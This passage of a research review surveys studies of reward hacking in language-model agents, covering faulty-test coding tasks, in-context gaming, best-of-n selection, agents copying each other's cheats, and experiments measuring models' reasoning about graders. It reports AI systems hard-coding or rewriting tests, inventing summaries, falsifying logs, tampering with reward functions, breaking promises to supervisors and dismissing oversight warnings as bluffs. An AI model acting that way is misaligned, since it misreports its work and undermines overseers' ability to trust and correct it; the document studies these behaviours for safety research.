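Gridworlds are very different from the work that language-model agents usually do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how often models gamed each of eight settings closer to ordinary tasks. Two are the programming tasks with a faulty unit test, one with easy problems and one with hard ones. In a third coding task, an agent must summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and the checking program accepts any answer in the right format. The agent games the task if it invents a summary without reporting the missing file.

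The other five settings involve no coding. A sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. A customer service agent can withhold the link to a rating form from angry customers. An email assistant can advise its user to ignore a message recommending a rival assistant. Two multiple-choice tasks offer high scores for a wrong answer or a harmful action. Among the frontier models tested, Grok 4 gamed these settings most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

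One study compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and its results bear directly on where gaming comes from. Gaming rose least, by 32%, in OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained this way. In the other three pairs, it rose by at least 56%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found substantially more gaming in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3, the model it was trained from.

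The rise averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Ability may explain part of the difference, because some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in more complicated settings, such as the article task, and so had no opportunity to game them. The later models also mentioned facts that made gaming possible, such as the format check, more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine whether these models noticed such facts more often or only mentioned them more.

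Longer reasoning should reduce gaming if gaming is a reflex that careful thought corrects, but increase it if models work out their exploits by reasoning. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all. So the effect of reasoning effort is weak and probably depends on both the model and the task.

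Changes to the prompt had larger effects. Telling models what to do if a task was impossible greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models and Grok, but left it unchanged or slightly higher in the others. In the article task, this instruction brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%. Naming the exploit and forbidding it reduced gaming in every model but Claude Sonnet 3.7, which started at a low rate. This second instruction almost eliminated gaming in the sales task, but reduced it much less in the tasks with a faulty unit test. Developers often can't write such a prompt, because they don't know in advance which exploits a task allows.

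### Particular exploits and general habits

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models were reusing particular exploits or had learned a general habit of doing whatever the grader accepts, because they had no access to the models' training environments. Gaming rose more in coding tasks, which suggests that the models had practised it there, but it also rose in other tasks, which suggests that something more general carried over from training as well.

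Khalifa and colleagues controlled how their models were trained. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on examples of o4-mini's cheating gamed almost entirely by rewriting the test so that it always passed. A 3B model that discovered gaming through reinforcement learning alone never changed the test, and instead changed the target number to one it could reach. The 7B model apparently learned its technique from the examples, although the difference in size could also explain why the two models behaved differently.

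The researchers then gave trained models a different set of programming problems, HumanEval, with some tests visible and others hidden. Among the 7B model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that gamed them rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model mostly gamed the tests by hard-coding the visible answers, which was not the technique it had practised. This is the best evidence here for a general habit of gaming, but the new task was still a coding task, and the researchers relied on a language model to identify the gaming.

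In a further run, the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning the 7B model. Gaming then stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, even though the test was just as easy to rewrite, so reinforcement learning on a gameable task was not enough to produce gaming in this model. But two of the original eight models learned to game the test without any such examples, so removing cheating solutions does not guarantee that a model won't find an exploit on its own.

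## Gaming during a task, without any weight updates

Freezing the weights of the CoastRunners boat would leave it circling the same lagoon, because training stored the exploit there. A language model's next action depends on its weights and also on its context, the text it can read at that moment. Its policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, c)$$

where $c$ holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened, its earlier attempts and their scores, and any messages from other agents. During a task $\theta$ stays fixed but $c$ keeps growing, so the agent's behaviour can change.

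Some agents trained from scratch can do this too. Since 2016, researchers have trained small networks on many related games so that they can improve at a new one by reading their own past actions and rewards. Ordinary language models show some of this ability without training designed for it.

### Planning from a description of the grader

An agent that can read how its work will be scored may not need trial and error to game the score. In the article-summary task described earlier, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recorded Claude Sonnet 3.7 reading the scoring program and then inventing a summary of the missing article, before it had received any score.

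One transcript can't show how much the description of the grader mattered. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this as part of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty visible test, which no correct program could pass. They were told not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

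Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that a submission counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that had an empty record but not the sentence.

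Agents in both groups could run the tests and discover that honest code failed. The sentence added only what the grader would do with that result, and it did not describe an exploit or lift any rule.

### Trying, reading the score and revising

Early work on gaming without weight updates studied feedback loops. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues had language models repeatedly revise tweets to attract more engagement, and found that the tweets also became more toxic. They called the effect in-context reward hacking. They measured harm by toxicity, a side effect that the engagement score did not cover.

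Later that year, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a proxy, a model's scores for essays, with human judgement of essay quality. They started with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, gave each essay written feedback and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy, the author, revised it. This cycle, known as iterative self-refinement, ran five times. The researchers varied whether each copy saw one or three earlier rounds, which produced 92 series of essays per model. Three human raters scored each essay with the same rubric, and no rater saw two essays from the same series.

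When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and with GPT-3.5 it became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

Pan, He and colleagues suggest that the two copies shared the same blind spots, so the author drifted towards essays that the judge overrated. But in one of their controls, a third copy of the model, which scored each essay without seeing the dialogue, gave scores close to those of the human raters. If the essays exploited a fixed blind spot, this copy should have overrated them too. It seems more likely that the judge became more lenient as the dialogue went on. In the CoastRunners game, by contrast, the value of a target never changed.

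In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks whose scores they could raise only by gaming. In one task, gaming meant editing a checklist to mark research as finished when the model had not done it. After each failed attempt, the model received its reward and a request to reflect on how to improve, then tried again in the same context. GPT-4o-mini found the exploit in 2% of 512 such runs, but never in 10,000 separate single attempts. For other models, the rate rose from just above 0% on single attempts to as much as 97% with reflection.

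The feedback must have directed the search, because extra attempts alone do not explain the result. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts implies a success rate below about 0.03%, at 95% confidence, so even ten independent attempts would succeed in at most 0.3% of runs. However, the set-up encouraged gaming, because the researchers kept asking for a higher reward and honest work could not earn one. In the hardest task, which required rewriting its own reward function, the model never succeeded through reflection alone.

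Exploits found this way can also enter the weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts at easier tasks. When the model had used reflection in those attempts, it later tampered with its reward function in two of three training runs, though very rarely. It never did so when it had made only a single attempt at each task.

More recent coding experiments show that gaming can be hard to distinguish from misplaced trust. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, then let models revise their programs over eight rounds of feedback. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate. In most of the models, the most common error was changing the program to solve a different problem from the one stated. A programmer who trusted the tests might do the same,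 thinking they had misread the problem.

Hard-coded answers are a clearer sign of gaming, and they became more common after reinforcement learning. In Qwen3 8B, their number rose from 73 to 435, and errors of all kinds rose from 229 to 855. When Chen and colleagues included wrong test results in the training data, total errors fell to 85, including 15 hard-coded answers. The model had learned to keep a correct program when a test was wrong, although it did slightly worse on a separate benchmark.

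Revising work to raise a score also often fails to improve the work when nobody has tampered with the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents repeatedly rewrote code to improve a measured score. The score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU code and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms. These figures may include lucky measurements and ordinary overfitting as well as exploits.

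### Generating many candidates and keeping the best

Gaming can also arise when the model never sees a score. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program asks the model for $n$ separate answers, scores each with a proxy reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. With more candidates, the returned answer is more likely to be one whose proxy score is too high.

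To analyse this, they replace each proxy score with its percentile $u$, between 0 and 1, among the model's ordinary answers. All $n$ candidates fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $n u^{n-1}$. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward of answers at percentile $u$, the expected true reward of the winner is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Suppose the proxy ranks answers correctly, except that its top 5% are worthless answers that exploit it. Then $r(u) = u$ up to 0.95 and 0 above that, which gives $f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$.

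| Candidates | Average proxy percentile | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while true reward peaks at four candidates and then collapses. The model produces exploits at the same 5% rate in every row, and only the selection changes.

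This rise and fall is common but not universal. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so it may also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then recover. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold in every such case. For example, suppose answers are worth 1 if they lie in the bottom half of the proxy ranking or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. True reward then falls from 0.59 with one candidate to 0.37 with three, climbs to 0.70 with twenty, and falls again. The theorem does hold for best-of-$n$ if $r(u)$ changes direction at most once.

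Their correction, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, and finds the $n$ that satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

In the example above, the solution is about 3.9. HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring candidate but not always the top one. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 answers, the softer rule yielded about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ with about 50 or more candidates. In tests with trained reward models, Khalaf and colleagues found cases where the proxy was so poor that the best choice was not to select at all.

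The correction needs true scores for a sample of answers, so it can be used when a slow, expensive judge can check a few of them, but not when nobody can measure the true objective. The experiments with trained reward models used another reward model as the "true" judge.

Limiting $n$ limits how far selection can move the output from the model's usual answers. This distance, measured by KL divergence, is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that a small distance does not guarantee safety. In an exact example with five possible outputs, when the proxy overrated two rare outputs, selection first raised true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10. When the proxy instead overrated the most common output, which was worthless, true reward fell from the start.

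### Copying an exploit seen in context

Most of Vaid's experiments examined whether agents copy one another. In the live teams, each agent could open a file with its teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of exposure, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, and teams working on those would both see and commit more cheating. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting the cheats. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

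| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore had a large effect on all three models. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested responded this way, as did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

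Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented copying. Copying fell from 96% to 68% after the addition of one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly all of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat saw it labeled "rejected", but 59 still copied it.

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain the effect of the labels. It would also fit the results of warnings from an honest teammate. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% when the record showed it as accepted. The cheat may also teach the agent a method, by showing it working code that passes a test no honest program can pass. Agents copied rejected cheats too,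 which supports this second explanation, so both probably contribute.

Cheating also carried over to a second problem, which agents solved in the same conversation as the first but with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. All these agents had the same weights, so the difference must have come from the text of the conversation, and most of it disappeared when that text was removed.

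Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. It reached 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited cheating to 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so cheating did not always carry over.

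The experiments covered a narrow range of models and tasks. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Two other studies suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), 420 teams of three agents attempted similar impossible tasks. A teammate's message admitting to cheating raised the cheating rate only from 62.9% to 66.2%, while a message from an honest teammate lowered it to 55.7%.

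The studies conflict less than they appear to. Ozer and colleagues told every agent that its task would be accepted when all tests passed, much like the sentence that caused so much cheating in Vaid's experiment. They also told agents that three earlier attempts had failed, and forbade only changes to the test file. Several of the seven models already cheated almost every time under these conditions, so a bad example could hardly increase their cheating.

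The ranking of models is less stable. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of code from an agent that had learned to game its tests. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of exploit in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Vaid's result for Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore not evidence that Claude models in general resist copying exploits.

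### Optimization without a delivered reward

Of the four routes, trial and revision within a context most resembles classical optimization, because the model receives rewards and changes its behaviour in response. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave GPT-4.1 and other models a task, placed each attempt and its numerical reward in the next prompt, and asked for another attempt. Performance improved over the rounds, and was worse when the researchers removed the rewards or shortened the history. They argue that a process so similar to reinforcement learning should count as reinforcement learning. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, also found that models learn from rewards in context, but that the process is unstable and models reason poorly about their errors.

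In best-of-$n$ sampling, the selection program does the optimizing, and the model may have no information about the score. Planning is the hardest case because the agent may act before any reward exists, so "optimization" can only mean that its actions depend on what it expects the grader to accept. Experimenters can test this by changing only the description of the grader. If behaviour moves towards what would score well under the new description, the agent is optimizing for the grader in a useful sense, whatever its motive. In Vaid's experiment, a single sentence about acceptance shifted behaviour in this way, at least for gpt-5.6-luna. When an agent copies a rejected cheat, it may be imitating rather than optimizing.

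### What frozen weights leave open

Freezing the weights fixes how a model responds to each context, but not which contexts it will encounter. An evaluator who tested gpt-5.6-luna agents alone would have seen 7% of them cheat, and could not have inferred that nearly all would cheat when they could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid therefore recommends evaluations in which agents can see the graded work of others. The weights still matter, since models responded very differently to the same record.

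Inspecting the weights has a similar limit. Even someone who understood them completely would have to predict how the model would respond to files, scores and messages that nobody has written yet. Some exploits are stored in text, such as prompts, which is easier to read than weights. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated change to a prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, and the system's precision in identifying defects had not improved.

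Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared exploits stored in prompts with exploits stored in weights. They used a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to earn more reward, and separately trained the same model with reinforcement learning. When the model gamed its tasks often, the rewritten instructions described the exploit more consistently than the trained model's reasoning did. Deleting the instructions that encouraged the exploit reduced gaming and raised true reward. The conditions were favourable because most runs explicitly asked the program to look for exploits, and the model that cleaned up the instructions knew which exploit to remove.

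An exploit that an agent devises within a single conversation leaves no lasting instructions to edit. Once the conversation ends, investigators have only its transcript and whatever files the agent changed.

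## Instructions and graders as competing specifications

The CoastRunners boat had only one specification, the points the game awarded, so it never had to choose between competing demands. A language-model agent usually has both an instruction in ordinary language and a grader. It may know how the grader works from its prompt or files, or may only guess, and it can read well enough to notice when the instruction and the grader disagree.

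### When behaviour reveals a priority

Suppose that an agent scores each possible answer $y$ by how well it follows the instruction, $I(y)$, and how well it satisfies the grader, $G(y)$, and picks the answer with the highest weighted total:

$$U(y) = w_I\, I(y) + w_G\, G(y)$$

Real models need not compute anything like this, but the formula helps to show what an observer can learn from their choices.

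If the instruction and the grader agree about every answer, then $I(y) = G(y)$ and $U(y) = (w_I + w_G)\, I(y)$, so any two positive weights lead to the same choice. A programmer who asks for a postage function and supplies thorough, correct tests will get the same program from an agent that follows instructions as from one that follows tests.

Weak tests reveal slightly more about whether an agent gives the instruction any weight. If the grader checks only twelve parcels, a correct function and a table of twelve memorized prices will both pass, but only the function follows the instruction. An agent that gives the instruction any weight should prefer the function if it can write one. But an agent that submits the table may have found the pricing rule too difficult.

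The weights matter most when no answer can satisfy both the instruction and the grader, for example because a test contains a wrong price. If each score is 0 or 1, the agent follows the grader when $w_G > w_I$ and the instruction when $w_I > w_G$. Its choice then shows which one it weights more, as long as it has noticed the conflict.

Often the agent can't see the grader and has to guess. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the grader rewarding the answer that violates the instruction, and $1-p$ the probability that the grader rewards the obedient answer. The agent disobeys when

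$$w_G\, p > w_I + w_G\,(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w_G\,(2p-1) > w_I$$

An agent that gives the grader twice as much weight as the instruction will still obey unless $p$ is above 75%. So obedience may mean that the agent puts the instruction first, or that it expects the grader to reward obedience. To find out which, an experimenter has to control what the agent believes about the grader.

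### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark whose unit tests contradict the written task, so no program can both follow the task and pass the tests. An agent's pass rate is therefore its cheating rate. Nishimura-Gasparian et al. and Vaid used the same principle when they put a faulty test into their programming problems.

An agent that passes such a task has departed from the description, but the pass doesn't show why. The tests usually come from the user too, so the agent may have trusted them over the description, as some models in the COBALT experiments may have done. *Steering RL Training*, which compares ways to prevent reward hacking, lists avoiding "instruction confusion" among its design principles and criticizes setups that supply incorrect tests or hint at wrong answers.

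Clear rules about precedence remove much of the doubt. An agent that cheated in Vaid's experiments broke a plain rule, even if it argued its way around the rule in its reasoning.

### A hint about the reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the conflict between instructions and grader to the choice of a number. The user asks for an even number, but metadata in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn the reward. The gaming rate is the share of answers that follow the metadata. The task takes almost no skill, so a model can't fail it for lack of ability.

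The researchers compared three versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Two were checkpoints (saved copies) from early and late in the part of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's capabilities. The third was the production model, which had also received safety training. The late checkpoint had a higher gaming rate than the other two versions, even when the researchers reworded the instructions.

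Whether the model followed the hint depended on the name of the metadata field. It ignored the hint when the field described a cost or a loss, and over training it increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade". The hint's prominence in such a short prompt therefore does not seem to be the only reason the model followed it. The late checkpoint also went to the effort of decoding a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and then followed it.

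Confusion about the user's wishes doesn't fully explain the results either. The late checkpoint still gamed some of the time when the prompt stated that following the hint would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. Announcing that a certain percentage of responses would be checked had some effect, but the model sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. When the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes decided this was a bluff.

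A hint in a prompt is still an odd kind of grader, and the model considered many interpretations of it before answering. Comparing the checkpoints is more informative than looking at any single checkpoint's gaming rate, because all three faced the same prompts. The early and late checkpoints differ only in how much reinforcement learning they had received, so the training changed how the model resolved the conflict. Safety training seems to have reversed or hidden some of this change. A commenter on the article notes that production o3 often reasons at length about being in a test when it ignores the hint, so part of the difference may be that it became better at recognizing traps.

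### Reasoning about graders during training

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines how the model's written reasoning changed during the same training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a task describes. For example, a coding agent is metagaming if it wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work, when the task mentions none. The agent may guess wrong, and it may still follow the instruction.

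A language model monitoring o3's reasoning flagged metagaming more often as capabilities training progressed, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. Explicit recognition that a task was testing o3's alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment tests, although this training had included no alignment tasks, and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. In one test, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the increase wasn't simply a result of o3 reasoning more about everything.

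The researchers observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over this period, so rewarded exploits are probably not the main reason the model learned to think about graders. Thinking about how someone will check a program can also help with honest work, for example by prompting the agent to handle cases that the visible tests leave out.

Misbehaviour did not always increase with metagaming. In one test, the model must complete a survey in private and then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. During training, the model considered a growing range of possible rewards and forms of oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

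Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. In Log Falsification, which pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in production o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

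Even the large improvement in Log Falsification is hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had not yet found a way to tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. In samples of ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies.

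### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, or discuss the grader at length and then do what the user asked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore changes models' beliefs about the grader and measures how their behaviour changes. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition covers graders in evaluations and monitors in ordinary use as well as rewards in training. It excludes the CoastRunners boat, which earned a high reward without any concept of a grader.

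Their method, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, trains models on invented documents written as if certain facts were true. For example, it can set the grader against OpenAI's leadership over two ways of building a list in Python, list comprehensions and for-loops:

1. The researchers describe a world in which OpenAI's code grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which the company's leadership wants for-loops.
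2. A language model extracts facts from each description and turns them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. These describe what the grader or the leadership prefers, but not how AI models respond, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total, with equal amounts about the grader and the leadership.
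4. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
5. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions. The prompts mention neither preference.

The documents have to include an opposing preference because a model can extend a belief about one party to another. In early trials, the researchers taught models only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned only that graders reward comprehensions might use them because it inferred that users wanted them too.

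Suppose that a model shows a feature, such as comprehensions, at rate $q_1$ after learning that the grader prefers it and the developer prefers the opposite, and at rate $q_2$ after learning the reverse. The researchers compare the two copies by their log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Raw percentages would understate the effect on a very common or very rare feature, because a rate near 100% or 0% has little room to move. To avoid infinite values, the researchers estimate each rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where the feature appears in $k$ of $n$ samples.

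The gap measures how much influence the grader has compared with the developer. As a simple illustration, let the log-odds of the feature be $b + g\,x_G + d\,x_D$. Here $b$ is the model's usual tendency, $g$ and $d$ are the influence of the grader and the developer, and each $x$ is $+1$ if that party prefers the feature and $-1$ if it prefers the opposite. Then

$$\Delta = (b + g - d) - (b - g + d) = 2(g - d)$$

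The usual tendency cancels out, and so does any effect shared by the two sets of training documents. A positive result means the grader has more influence than the developer, but the developer may still have some.

### The honesty test

Coding style has no right answer, so Højmark and colleagues also ran a version about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then took a test called Broken Promises Coding, in which the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task but gets access only if it promises a supervisor never to use it. The model can therefore finish only by breaking its promise.

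The table shows how often each copy broke the promise. The researchers reported percentages, which the formula above converts into log-odds gaps.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

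For the late checkpoint the calculation is

$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} = 1.901 - (-2.314) \approx 4.2$$

and for the early one it is

$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} - \ln\frac{0.24}{0.76} = -0.405 - (-1.153) \approx 0.75$$

Believing that the grader rewarded completion instead of honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training.

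The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of these documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behaviour, while learning that it rewards honesty made the checkpoint much more honest. This would make sense if the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either kind of fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents drew attention to honesty. The leadership's demand for honesty may have restrained the early checkpoint, but it seems to have had almost no effect on the late one.

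A second test, a version of Log Falsification, gave the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

### The trend in coding style

The experiments on coding style were broader, covering whether a program uses comprehensions or for-loops, whether it uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it handles errors or stops when they occur. The researchers tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. To do this, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

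Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in short Python problems and in Broken Promises Coding, but uncertain in programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. In coding tasks with moral dilemmas, the gap between grader and user probably shrank. The agentic exercises most resemble the ordinary work of coding agents, so the uncertain result there is a reason for caution about how widely the trend applies.

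The o3 results all come from one training run, and mostly from short, simple tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no gap in an unfamiliar model, they could not tell whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the fine-tuning had failed.

### Checking the method on models with known priorities

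To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short Python problems, the method correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please. But in the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average.

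The researchers attribute this failure to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had worked less well than the other two kinds. But a method biased towards the grader would give the same result, for instance if documents about graders were more believable than those about users. A constant bias would distort the gap at each checkpoint without creating a trend across them, so the bias would have to grow during training to explain the trend. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did for all four parties, which is weak evidence against a growing bias.

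Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided a more independent check by supplying two models that had learned through reinforcement learning to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it was 15 points compared with 2. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so practising one exploit seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general, at least in coding.

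### Memory and suspicion

The growing gap may partly reflect which preferences the models recalled. In the four sets of tasks where the researchers checked, the models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences much more often than those of the other parties, which almost never came up. The late checkpoint also referred to the documents more often than the early one did. When a model recalls only the grader's preference, it has no competing preference to weigh, so it is not choosing the grader over the developer. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader rewards single quotation marks but not that the leadership wants double ones, and it uses single ones.

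When Højmark and colleagues repeated their analysis using only samples in which the model's reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly, the gap in the grader's favour still grew. But in each of ten sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, and it did not require the model to recall both sides of the conflict. A transcript from the honesty test is clearer evidence that the model puts the grader first, although the researchers chose it as an illustration. The late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader would fail an honest refusal because the unit tests would not pass, and breaks its promise.

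Højmark and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment in which they stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints tended to follow the grader, but the late checkpoint did not consistently do so more than the early one. When the preferences were in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had larger gaps.

The researchers think the late checkpoint was more likely to suspect a test and try to guess what the tester wanted. Tests of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, showed that such suspicion can easily change the result. When the preferences were in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over the leadership by 19 points and over the user by 40. After the researchers added a short label containing "subtle_bug", it favoured the leadership over the grader by 9 points and the user over the grader by 5.

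This explanation is plausible, but the argument is partly circular. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and they trust document fine-tuning more than prompting partly because it shows this growth and prompting does not. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its response to preferences in a prompt. The prompting results support the conclusion that both checkpoints often put the grader first, but the evidence that this tendency grew comes mainly from document fine-tuning and the toy environment.

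### Other explanations for reasoning about graders

Some critics doubt that reasoning about a grader is evidence that a model wants to please it. To respond sensibly to a prompt, a model has to work out where the prompt came from and what its writer wants. The writer of an artificial test is usually an evaluator, so metagaming may be little more than careful reading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya partly agree, describing metagaming as broadly useful and not harmful in itself. The objection is weaker against the fine-tuning experiments, because both copies of the model received the same prompts and differed only in what they had learned from the documents.

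Another explanation is that training leaves models with habits that once earned reward and persist whatever the grader rewards now. A habit of finishing tasks could explain why the late o3 checkpoint usually broke its promise, but not why it mostly kept its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty.

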